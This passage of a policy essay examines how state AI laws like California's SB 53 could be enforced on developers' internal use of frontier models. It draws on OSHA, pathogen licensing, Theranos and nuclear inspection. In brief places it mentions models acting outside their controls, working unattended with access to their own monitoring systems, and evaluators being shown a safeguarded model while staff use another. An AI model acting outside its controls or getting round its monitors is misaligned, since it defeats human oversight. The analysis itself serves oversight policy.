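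The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, examined 1,744 complaints of retaliation over COVID-19 safety from April to early August 2020. OSHA had dismissed or closed 54% of them without an investigation and resolved 2%. The 2% figure sounds worse than it is, because few investigations finish within four months. The 54% is harder to excuse, because a right to complain about retaliation does little for workers if nobody has time to investigate.

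### Where the comparison breaks down

Workplace safety law is easier to enforce because the people at risk are usually also the witnesses. A worker who loses a finger has a strong reason to report it, and colleagues who use the same machine have reason to support the report. In the running example, the engineers know about the breach but are in no danger, and they gain from getting their results early.

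The people whom an internal model could harm are mostly outside the company and don't know that the model exists. Chemical plants endanger both their workers and the people living nearby, and in 1990 Congress dealt with the two dangers separately. It told OSHA to write rules to protect the workers and the Environmental Protection Agency to write rules to protect the neighbors. AI developers mainly need rules of the second kind, and regulators can't rely on the people at risk to report breaches of those rules.

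Workplace hazards are also better understood than the risks of using AI models internally. Falls, electrocution, being struck by an object and getting caught between objects account for more than half of construction deaths, so inspectors know what to look for. Experts still disagree about which safeguards would contain a capable model, so it is hard to judge whether a developer's risk review was good enough. An inspector could still easily check whether someone signed the review before the developer started using the model. The comparison with OSHA is therefore much stronger for rules about procedure than for rules about acceptable risk.

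OSHA can learn from thousands of similar sites, which is how the economists could detect a 9.4% fall in injuries. Suppose that ten AI developers together average five serious accidents a decade, and that inspections would halve that to 2.5. Even without inspections, there would be two or fewer accidents in about one decade out of eight by luck alone, so after ten years officials still could not be confident that the inspections had worked.

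They could instead count how many models developers began using before the promised review. That count would show whether developers kept their promises, but not whether the promises made anyone safer.

An inspector who comes months later can still see an unguarded saw if no one has fitted a guard. Unreviewed use of a model may have ended by then, so OSHA's methods would work only if the company had to keep records of its computing jobs.

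### How many inspectors AI developers would need

With so few large developers, a regulator could inspect all of them often. Suppose there are ten, and that each inspection takes six people, the size of METR's team inside Anthropic, four weeks, including preparation and the report. Inspecting every developer once a quarter would take 960 weeks of work a year (10 developers × 4 inspections × 6 people × 4 weeks). If each inspector works 44 weeks a year, that is about 22 inspectors. Adding half as many lawyers, managers and support staff brings the total to 33. At $300,000 a person, including overheads, they would cost $9.9 million a year.

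| Arrangement for ten developers | Inspectors | Total staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection a year | 5 to 6 | About 8 | $2.4 million |
| One inspection a quarter | About 22 | About 33 | $9.9 million |
| Six resident inspectors at each developer | 60 | 90 | $27 million |

These are rough guesses, but generous by OSHA's standards. OSHA's 1,271 federal enforcement staff averaged about 24 inspections each in fiscal 2025. At that pace, fewer than two people could do 40 inspections a year. The estimate allows about twenty times as much work per inspection, because comparing records across a research cluster takes longer than checking a worksite's guardrails.

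The quarterly program would cost about 4% of OSHA's $243 million federal enforcement budget. If the ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about $1 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Staffing the program would be harder than funding it, because the regulator would need people whom the developers also want to employ.

Quarterly inspections would suit the running example. An inspector who arrived in April could find the late signature by comparing the same records an auditor would. A yearly inspection could also find it, but perhaps only just before California's time limit for a penalty ran out. Resident inspectors could examine usage logs before the company deleted them, and might even stop the work before the three weeks ended.

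### Using existing workplace safety law against a developer

Nobody appears to have used workplace safety law against an AI developer over its internal use of a model, or to have formally proposed doing so. The nearest proposal is Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, which would send retaliation complaints to the Labor Department but would not give OSHA power over AI models. OSHA's role in retaliation cases may shrink, because its budget request would move cases under every law except section 11(c) to a new Office of Civil Rights.

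An AI developer is an employer, so inspectors can already enter its offices and data centers to check on its workers' safety. If an internal model controlled a robot arm that could crush a technician, the general duty clause might apply, and an inspector could ask who had approved the model's use. In the running example, the model only launches experiments on a computer cluster, so workplace safety law would give California's inspectors no reason to ask about the missing signature, though they could cite the company for exposed wiring in the same building.

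## The comparison with laboratory licensing

A license is official permission that someone must hold before starting work. A chemical plant must finish its own safety review before starting up, but it doesn't need an official's approval. The state AI laws don't require anything like a license either. New York's register will record which companies build frontier models, but no official there has to approve how a company uses one.

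If California required a license before any new model could work unattended on a research cluster, the state in the running example would no longer have to argue about what the company's framework meant. A job record from 3 March and the absence of a license on that date would prove the breach. The company would also have to supply the facts about the model to get its license, whereas today the Attorney General must know what to subpoena. And officials could stop the work by suspending the license.

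A license would not, however, make the overnight jobs easier for outsiders to see. Two American systems for licensing laboratories show how much this visibility matters.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes it as the only federal biosafety regime with enforceable legal penalties. Other laboratories mostly follow guidance, which binds them only if they accept federal money that requires them to follow it.

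A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must tell the program which agents it will hold, who will have access, what work it will do and which rooms it will use. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. The FBI checks each person's records and repeats the check every three years. The laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval before transferring an agent, and immediately report any theft, loss or release. A worker's exposure, for example through a needlestick, counts as a release.

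The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report gives these figures for 2024:

| Part of the program | 2024 figure | Nearest equivalent for internal AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organizations | 230 | Developers or their research clusters |
| People with approved access | 8,902, with 18 refused during the year | Staff who can copy or change a model's weights |
| Approved changes to registrations | 960 | Further training, or new permissions for a model |
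| Restricted experiments | 2 requests, both approved | A model helping to train its successor |
| Inspections | 196 | None in the state laws |
| Reported releases | 273, of which 83 came from registered organizations | A model acting outside its controls |
| Suspensions and revocations | 0 | None in the state laws |

The other 190 releases happened at places without a registration, such as hospital laboratories that handled a patient's sample before learning what was in it. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill.

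A laboratory that breaks the rules generally has 30 days to fix the problem unless it agrees to a longer corrective plan. The program can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, or refer the laboratory for fines. It did not suspend or revoke any registration in 2024. In its report, the program cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories obey the rules, which may be true, though the number also depends on how much inspectors notice.

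Laboratory licensing also depends on budgets. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, and a lapse in federal funding limited its operations for 43 days that autumn.

### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and can damage the heart and nervous system, into a sealed chamber. She became infected while cleaning the chamber. CDC inspectors arrived 13 days later for a routine visit and recorded 47 departures from the rules but missed every violation that later became a scandal. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony from Congress's watchdog agency, describes most of these events.

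The inspectors couldn't have found the infection, because the researcher did not fall ill for more than six weeks. They had a better chance of finding that the university had no approval to spray *Brucella*. Doctors confirmed the infection in April, and the researcher told the university, which was legally required to tell the CDC but did not. In November, GAO's staff met all the officials who knew about the infection and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a listed agent, but none of them mentioned the case.

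The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin, learned of the infection about a year later from documents it had obtained through public-records requests. The CDC stopped the *Brucella* work there in April 2007 and all the university's work with listed agents on 30 June. Now that the agency knew where to look, 18 investigators found missing vials, experiments without approval and at least seven cases of unapproved people having access, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

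In early 2008, more than seven months into the suspension, Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million fine for biosafety violations. The university had proposed $10,000, and most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that the rules allowed up to $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations, or over $6 million in total.

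An AI developer would be harder to catch this way. Texas A&M is a public university, so outsiders could demand its records. They can't demand a frontier developer's records, or even the reports it files under the state AI laws.

### Theranos and tests that never left the laboratory

The blood-testing company Theranos built a machine called the Edison and used it on patients' samples in its own laboratory, but never sold the machine or its tests to other laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration reviews test kits that companies sell, but at the time it generally left alone tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. The main federal check was therefore the license that the laboratory needed under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. An AI model that its developer never releases falls into much the same regulatory gap, but the developer needs no equivalent license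 to use it.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces those rules. Its inspectors check staff qualifications, records, quality control and proficiency testing. In quality control, a laboratory runs a sample with a known value to check that its machine is accurate. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends samples to laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory must handle those samples the same way it handles patients' samples.

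*USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court opinion upholding the fraud convictions of Theranos's two leaders, recounts testimony from two employees. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate hired straight from college, said the company's Edison device failed quality control about a quarter of the time. Mark Pandori, a laboratory director, said Theranos ran its proficiency tests on other manufacturers' machines while using the Edison on patients. An AI developer could do something similar by giving evaluators the public version of a model while its staff used one without safeguards.

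Managers dismissed the employees' concerns. In 2014 another employee, Tyler Shultz, complained under a false name to New York's laboratory regulator about the proficiency tests. An official replied that the practice he described would break the rules, but federal inspectors didn't arrive until the following year. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, writes in his book *Bad Blood* that a state inspector on an earlier routine visit, in late 2013, never saw the room with the Edisons because managers had told staff not to go in or out of it while the inspector was there.

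Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, when Theranos had been testing customers of the Walgreens pharmacy chain for two years. Inspectors came unannounced within days. They found quality-control failures in tests run on the Edison and on modified commercial machines, and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

CMS then had much less to prove than a prosecutor would, since Theranos had to show that its laboratory was sound and CMS did not have to show that anyone had lied. In January 2016 CMS gave Theranos ten days to show that it was fixing the problems, with possible sanctions including daily fines, on-site monitoring and suspension, as Nusca (2016) reported in Fortune. In March CMS rejected the company's evidence as incomplete, according to the trade publication Dark Daily (2016).

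Theranos eventually voided every result from the Edison. In July CMS announced that it would revoke the license and bar the owners from running a laboratory for at least two years. FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* reports that the laboratory had submitted no quality-control records from before May 2014. The revocation would take effect only after 60 days, and appeals could delay it further, KQED noted. In a 2017 settlement, CMS dropped the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed to stay out of laboratory work for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

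A $30,000 fine was trivial for a company that investors had valued at $9 billion, but losing permission to test blood was far more serious. The revocation also came sooner than the criminal convictions. CMS announced it ten months after Cheung's letter, while the criminal case didn't produce convictions until 2022. Prosecutors later used the inspection report as evidence of what Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive, knew.

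The license gave officials the power to enter the laboratory and stop its work, but they did little with that power until an insider told them where to look. Theranos is therefore good evidence that licensing can stop violations once they are known, but weak evidence that it can detect them. An engineer who reported the three weeks in the running example would be in Cheung's position, except that no agency could send inspectors the same week.

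### Whether models can be licensed like pathogens

The Select Agent Program can name the organisms it covers, because biologists broadly agree about which pathogens are deadly and species names are stable. Its list still lags behind events. According to GAO's 2007 testimony, the SARS virus was not on the list four years after the SARS outbreak. Nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous models. The laws use training computation as a proxy for danger, and experts dispute how good a proxy it is.

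Pathogens are also easier to count than copies of a model, though the difference is smaller than it seems. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, and officials have found listed agents at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003. Bacteria multiply, so a thief can take a trace and leave the number of vials unchanged. Model weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them perfectly without culturing anything or removing any of the original. But a frontier model needs many expensive chips to do much work, so a license could apply to running a model on a cluster, which leaves job records, rather than to possessing a copy.

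Models also change faster than laboratories do. In 2024 the program approved 960 changes, about four for each registered organization. A developer that trains a model further every day could need that many approvals in a week. If the license covered only "material" changes, the developer would again be deciding for itself what counts as material.

An AI regulator could avoid ranking every model by danger by adapting the program's rule on restricted experiments. The program lets most work go ahead under a laboratory's general registration and requires separate approval for only a few kinds of experiment, such as making certain pathogens resistant to drugs. The regulator could similarly license each developer's research cluster once and require specific approval for a short list of uses, such as letting a model train its successor or work unattended with access to the systems that monitor it.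 Officials would still have to agree on the list.

### The case for a license and the objections

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale and could take licenses away. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Neither statement was specifically about internal use. The argument for a license is in some ways stronger there, because customers and outside researchers can't find the model's faults.

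Suspension would also deter more than the current fines. If getting one team's results three weeks sooner is again worth $5 million to the company, a 35-week suspension, about as long as Texas A&M's, would cost about $58 million for one team and $580 million for ten. At a 5% chance of being caught, the expected cost of a ten-team suspension is about $29 million, far more than the $5 million gain. The expected cost of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, at the same chance of being caught, is $50,000.

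Regulators may hesitate to impose such an expensive sanction for a late signature, and the threat won't deter companies that don't believe it. Threatening to suspend one cluster or one type of work would be more credible. Harsh sanctions also give companies a stronger reason to hide mistakes. GAO noted that research institutions may fail to report infections because they fear bad publicity and the suspension of their work.

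Licensing could place a large burden on research. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the select agent rules. Afterwards, each published paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding. The rules probably don't explain all of the increase, because biodefense money surged in the same years and some of it paid for buildings and equipment. Approval can also be slow. Of the 15 new applications the select agent program handled in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019, though some applicants may have caused their own delays. Even a six-month wait would be longer than some AI models stay internal.

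Regulators might hold up a harmless model, or they might license a dangerous one and so reassure people who should worry. Theranos held a valid license throughout the two years in which it gave patients unreliable results. An AI agency could avoid most such mistakes by checking only procedure, but its licenses would then be little evidence of safety.

Licensing also tends to favor established companies, which have lawyers to complete the forms and models already in use while newcomers wait for approval. This is a serious objection to licensing AI in general, but a weaker one to licensing internal use of the largest models, because anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford to apply. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold, as the state laws do, would protect newcomers, but it would also exempt companies that sell nothing.

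### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear power has the most intensive form of licensing. Since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at plants, normally at least two per site. They can go almost anywhere without notice and see records as the operator makes them. The commission reassigns them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Unlike the evaluators now working inside AI companies, they don't need the operator's consent, and their agency can order a reactor to shut down.

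Even this oversight can fail. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked there throughout. The commission had drafted an order in late 2001 to shut the plant for an inspection, but then let it run until February. Its inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision. The commission later fined the company $5.45 million, far less than the plant's two-year closure cost the owner.

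Inspectors at Davis-Besse had to recognize slow damage inside equipment that people could rarely approach. The breach in the running example would be easier to spot, because an inspector could find it in the cluster's job records the next morning.

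## The argument that unenforceable rules are worse than none

California has no resident inspectors at AI developers, no license to suspend and little chance of noticing a late risk review. It is tempting to conclude that such a rule does more harm than good. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials will rarely find breaches of rules on internal use.
2. Careful developers therefore bear the cost of the rules, while careless ones avoid it.
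3. The public and legislators believe the problem is under control and stop seeking better rules.
4. People who see the rules ignored lose respect for other rules too.

Therefore it would be better to have no rule.

The first premise is largely true today, because the state's powers are weak and it relies on insiders. But the conclusion also depends on the other three premises, which are predictions about how companies, voters and engineers will behave.

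### Who argues this about AI

Few published works on AI policy defend the full argument, though parts of it are common. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* comes close to the premise that unenforceable rules give false reassurance. It says an approach like SB 53's would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". Yet it also calls SB 53 a start. Kwon and Casper write that current rules have "the appearance of comprehensive AI governance", but they want to extend those rules to internal use rather than repeal them.

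Other critics make a similar charge about more specific measures, which they consider too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects to late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* attacks a federal plan for reviewing new models that companies could apparently decline to join.

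Some people did warn that SB 53 could make things worse, but they feared it would constrain companies too much. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports OpenAI's warning that legislators might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's environmental review law, which critics blame for slowing housing construction.

The nearest formal result is in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the paper's model, one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the second company only, the first has less reason to spend money on safety, because it knows the second must bring the product up to the standard anyway. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been with no standard.

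This result doesn't apply to internal use. It assumes strict penalties, so companies obey the standard, and the problem is where the regulator set it. With internal use, the same company builds and uses the AI model, so it can't leave the safety work to anyone else.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accept much of the argument about detection but reject its conclusion. They expect that, without required outside checks, California will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. They also point out that a company could satisfy the law with a framework that amounts to saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Still, they call the act a good first step and want a federal law that adds audits, safety standards and emergency powers. They oppose Congress adopting SB 53 as it stands because federal laws are so hard to update.

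### Fuller and symbolic compliance

The idea that unapplied rules damage the law is much older than AI regulation. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides cases without any rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, words them obscurely, lets them contradict one another, demands the impossible and changes them too often. Finally, his judgments bear no relation to the rules he announced. This last failure is a lack of what Fuller called "congruence between official action and declared rule". He thought a complete failure in any one of the eight ways would leave a country with no legal system.

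Fuller gives the argument less support than he seems to. He was worried about officials who disregard their own rules, such as a tax inspector who lets friends off. An attorney general who never hears about the three weeks of unreviewed work in the running example has not disregarded anything. Fuller's concern would apply if the Attorney General learned of many late reviews and acted on none of them. SB 53 is more exposed to two of Rex's other failures, because its key word "extensively" is obscure and companies can change the frameworks they have to follow whenever they like.

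Sociologists have found that companies can respond to a vague, weakly enforced law with symbolic compliance. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because these look legitimate, while keeping daily work separate from them. Lauren Edelman found this pattern after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote policies and created grievance procedures, whether or not they changed whom they hired.

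A 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues of about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination found that, over the decades, judges became more likely to treat employers' formal policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Similarly, if an AI model caused harm, a judge might take the developer's published framework and signed risk reviews as proof of care, even if staff signed the reviews without reading them. A weak rule requiring such documents would then have made a careless company harder to sue.

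But formal structures can be effective. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared diversity programs at 708 American workplaces. Training managers about bias did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Making particular people responsible, for example by appointing staff or a committee, led to the broadest gains. For AI, this suggests that a named head of safety who must sign off before work starts is more useful than a published statement of principles.

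### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-known evidence on rules without sanctions comes from Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the main American chemical trade association began in 1989. Nash explains that trade associations adopted such codes in industries the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy, such as chemicals.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care code worked and concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. According to Michael Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Responsible Care members in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and product type.

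Outsiders also had trouble checking what members did. Campaigners who phoned chemical companies for *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) found that more than 75% did not answer seven basic questions about the chemicals at their sites. They accused the industry of advertising its openness while lobbying for something else in Washington. This resembles the false reassurance in the argument, though the campaigners were not reassured.

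Slower progress among members does not prove that the code slowed them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists adverse selection among the problems with such programs, meaning that the worst performers may have the most to gain from joining. A heavy polluter could join to benefit from the other members' reputation without changing its practices. If so, members might have lagged even without the program.

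SB 53 differs from Responsible Care because it applies to every large frontier developer, so companies can't choose whether to join, and because the Attorney General can seek fines. Responsible Care is therefore weak evidence that a rarely enforced law is worse than no law. It does give good reason not to rely on voluntary promises, which are what would remain if California repealed SB 53.

### Late parents and Colombian villagers

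Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began charging parents about $3 for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six centers, with no similar increase at the four that never had a fine. When the six centers dropped the fine about three months later, parents kept arriving late.

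One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had not known how the center would react, and they learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small charge. The second explanation fits SB 53 well, because a developer that once feared an unpredictable public scandal now knows that the act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

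However, the centers saw and charged every late parent, so the study shows the effect of a penalty that was too small and provides no evidence about breaches that nobody detects. The parents who chose to be late also paid the fine themselves, whereas in the running example the engineers take the shortcut and the company would pay. Parents' punctuality did not recover when the fine ended, so the study is a better reason to avoid creating a tiny penalty than to repeal an existing one.

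An experiment in rural Colombia is closer to the problem of weak enforcement. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, asked villagers to play a game in groups of eight. In each round, every player chose how many months, up to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more earned the player more but damaged the water that everyone used. The group would earn the most if each player chose one month. If all of them considered only their own earnings, each would choose six, and the group would earn about 24% of that maximum.

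Suppose seven players choose two months each. The eighth player earns 776 points by choosing eight months and 652 by choosing three. Choosing eight instead of three gains that player 124 points, but the other seven lose 71 each, or 497 in total.

After some rounds without rules, the researchers told some groups that the government now limited everyone to one month. Each player had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected, with a penalty of 100 points for every month over the limit. The expected penalty was 6.25 points for each extra month, too small to make a selfish player obey but enough, in theory, to reduce the damage. Instead, players under the rule behaved more selfishly on average and earned less than they had without it. Groups that had no rule but could talk between rounds did much better than the regulated groups.

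This is evidence that a weakly enforced rule can be worse than none. The chance of an inspection, about 6%, is also close to the 5% chance of a fine assumed for the running example. The rule seems to have done harm by displacing the restraint the villagers already showed for one another's sake. The same could happen at an AI developer whose engineers hold back because they worry about the technology, if they come to see safety as a matter for the legal department. It is less likely at a company where the schedule already overrides such worries, because there is little restraint to lose. Unlike an AI developer, the villagers were also individuals playing for small sums, without a safety team or lawyers to tell them what the rule required.

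### What a rule does when officials rarely find breaches

A rule can matter even if officials detect few breaches, because it changes what happens when one is discovered. Without SB 53, the team in the running example would probably have broken no law by starting before the review. An engineer who told the Attorney General would then be reporting only a broken company promise, and the Labor Code's protection for reports of suspected legal violations would probably not apply.

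Professor Ekbia, quoted in Syracuse University's *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (2025), complains that the act puts the burden on whistleblowers "and their acts of conscience". He is right about the burden, but without the act employees would carry it with less legal protection.

The act also creates a written record. Even if no official reads a company's framework and summaries closely, a lawyer can later compare them with job records. If the company in the running example had told the state in a summary that it always completed reviews before unattended use, that summary would become evidence against it.

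Those documents could also help people who sue after an accident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the act turns debates about AI safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. In California, a defendant who breaks a safety statute can be presumed negligent if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Brookings is too optimistic, though, because each company largely writes its own standard, and the state has so far relied on older laws in its suit against OpenAI.

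The act gives a head of safety a stronger argument for delaying a project when the team is in a hurry. She can say that starting now would break state law, instead of citing only company policy, which a chief executive can waive. She can also ask for software that blocks unreviewed models. This may be the act's largest benefit, and it doesn't require the state government to know that the model exists. It does depend on managers who care about obeying the law, as many firms seem to even when the expected penalty is small.

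A law can also come before the means to enforce it. The commission that Congress created to enforce the 1964 ban on job discrimination could investigate complaints and seek settlements, but it could not sue private employers until 1972, seven years after the ban took effect. The EU's duties on AI developers applied for only a year before the European Commission could enforce them. A one-year wait is tolerable, but seven years would be a very long time in AI.

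### Whether careful developers lose out

Suppose a careful rival of the company in the running example waits three weeks for its own review, and results three weeks sooner are worth $5 million. The rival would give up that $5 million with or without SB 53, because it wants the review for its own reasons. The act adds an expected fine of about $50,000 for the careless company, so it narrows the gap between them very slightly rather than widening it.

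Brookings makes the stronger claim that the act levels the playing field by writing into law what major companies already say they do. This would be true only if the companies that had been ignoring their own promises began to keep them.

The act does put careful companies at a disadvantage in another way, because it penalizes broken promises and vague ones are hard to break. Anthropic's SB 53 document, which Gallagher describes as thin, and OpenAI's loosely worded framework may be early signs that companies are responding to this incentive. If other developers do the same, the law will have encouraged companies to promise less, and some may eventually drop their voluntary policies too. This is the best AI-specific evidence for the argument, but it comes from only a few documents, and companies were writing loose commitments before any law applied.

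### Whether weak rules stop legislators from asking for more

Legislators kept working on AI rules after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, which suggests that a weak law did not satisfy them. Illinois passed a law that added a yearly audit, and Governor Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, so the attack does not explain that law. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits. Two bills to go beyond SB 53 followed in December, and the attack probably helped bring them about.

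New York is a better case for the argument. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill its legislature first passed would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version instead follows the model of California's SB 53, with lower fines. SB 53 gave the governor and the industry a ready-made weaker alternative. They might have weakened the bill without it, since developers had lobbied against such rules for years, but SB 53 surely made weakening it easier.

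The choice is often between a modest rule and none. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the heaviest state proposals have failed, while more moderate ones have become law. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, Marcus argued in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that defeat would discourage reformers, because people would conclude that large technology companies always win. That prediction was too gloomy, since California passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Legislators in this field don't seem to give up easily after either a defeat or a partial success.

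### Whether ignored rules weaken respect for others

There is some evidence that people are more likely to break a rule when they see that others have broken a different one. In 2008 Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg reported an experiment in Groningen, the Netherlands, with a fence that blocked a shortcut to a parking lot. One sign banned people from squeezing through a gap in the fence, and another banned them from locking bicycles to it. When no bicycles were locked to the fence, 27% of people went through the gap, compared with 82% when the researchers had locked four bicycles to it.

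The passersby could see the bicycles, but hardly anyone can see that a risk review is late. This creates a tension in the argument. If nobody finds breaches, they can't make the public lose respect for the rules, and a falsely reassured public must believe that companies obey them.

The premise is more plausible for people inside the company. Engineers who watch one team skip a review without consequences may well skip the next one, and then neglect security too. But a company policy that managers ignored would have much the same effect. A law makes it worse only if employees expected the state to enforce it and took the state's inaction as permission.

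### The "trust but verify" defense

The main defense of SB 53 is that it is a way to gather evidence rather than a finished system of control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in September 2024, recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and whistleblowers and outside evaluators help check what the companies say.

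Singer, Ziosi and colleagues apply the idea to SB 53. They describe a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies record and report what they do should give legislators that evidence sooner. They add that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

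The defense explains persuasively why a state might start with weak rules. But it depends on the state verifying something, and companies submit summaries of their internal use without the underlying data, so the state is trusting them while verifying little. If the summaries are wrong, they could mislead the legislators they are supposed to inform.

The starting point may also become permanent. The California report warns that early policy choices can shape later ones, and New York's retreat to the Californian model is an example. Some defenders are no longer outsiders. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report and worked on the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another of the Carnegie writers, has joined the state office that receives the summaries. These ties are a reason to want someone else to do the verification, though they don't make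 the reasoning wrong.

### Worse than no rule, or worse than an enforceable one

Most critics of SB 53 show that it is worse than an enforceable rule would be. This is nearly always true, and it is a reason for audits, better records or larger fines. Showing that the act is worse than no rule is harder, because critics must identify a harm that the act causes and that outweighs whatever it achieves.

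An invented example shows how much depends on the chance of getting something better. Suppose a strong rule would prevent 50 units of harm and a weak one 10. If California passes nothing now, it has a 40% chance of passing the strong rule later, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 units. If it passes the weak rule first, and q is the chance that it still passes the strong one, the result is worth

50q + 10(1 − q)

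This is more than 20 as long as q is above 25%, so the weak rule would do more harm than good only if it reduced the chance of a strong one from 40% to below 25%. But if the weak rule prevents only 2 units of harm, q must stay above 37.5%, and even a small loss of political momentum would make the rule do more harm than good. The calculation leaves out the cost of complying and the harm done while everyone waits.

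A rule can therefore be worse than none in a few situations. It may change almost nothing inside companies but satisfy the people who might have demanded more, or it may legally block a better rule. If Congress adopted SB 53 as the national standard and overrode state laws, Illinois would lose its audits, and the country could be worse off than with no federal law. A rule can also do harm if it replaces restraint that already worked, as in Colombia, or if obeying it is so expensive that honest companies fall far behind dishonest ones.

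### A reporting duty, a framework duty and a ban

| | Reporting duty | Duty to follow one's own framework | Ban on a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Internal-use summaries every three months | No unattended work before a signed review | No model may help train its successor |
| Cost to a company that obeys | Low | Moderate, and partly under its control | Potentially very high |
| Main way it could do harm | Officials believe summaries that nobody has checked | Companies write vaguer promises | Less careful companies take the lead |
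| Worse than no rule if nobody can enforce it? | Probably not | Probably not, if the law sets minimum content | Quite possibly |

The argument is weakest against a reporting duty. A large developer can write a summary with little effort, and an official can at least see whether it arrived. Since the summaries are confidential, they can't do much to reassure the public. But officials may read several reassuring summaries and decide not to investigate. They could reduce that risk by telling the legislature which claims they have checked.

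It is harder to say whether a duty to follow one's own framework is better than no rule, because the company can reduce its exposure by promising less. In the running example, the law gives the engineers something to report and the head of safety something to cite, but a company that has removed every definite promise from its framework gives them neither. Legislators could prevent much of this by requiring frameworks to include a few definite promises, such as a dated review before unattended use. The duty could otherwise leave companies with weaker commitments than they would have made voluntarily. With that minimum, it is very likely better than no rule, even if officials rarely check.

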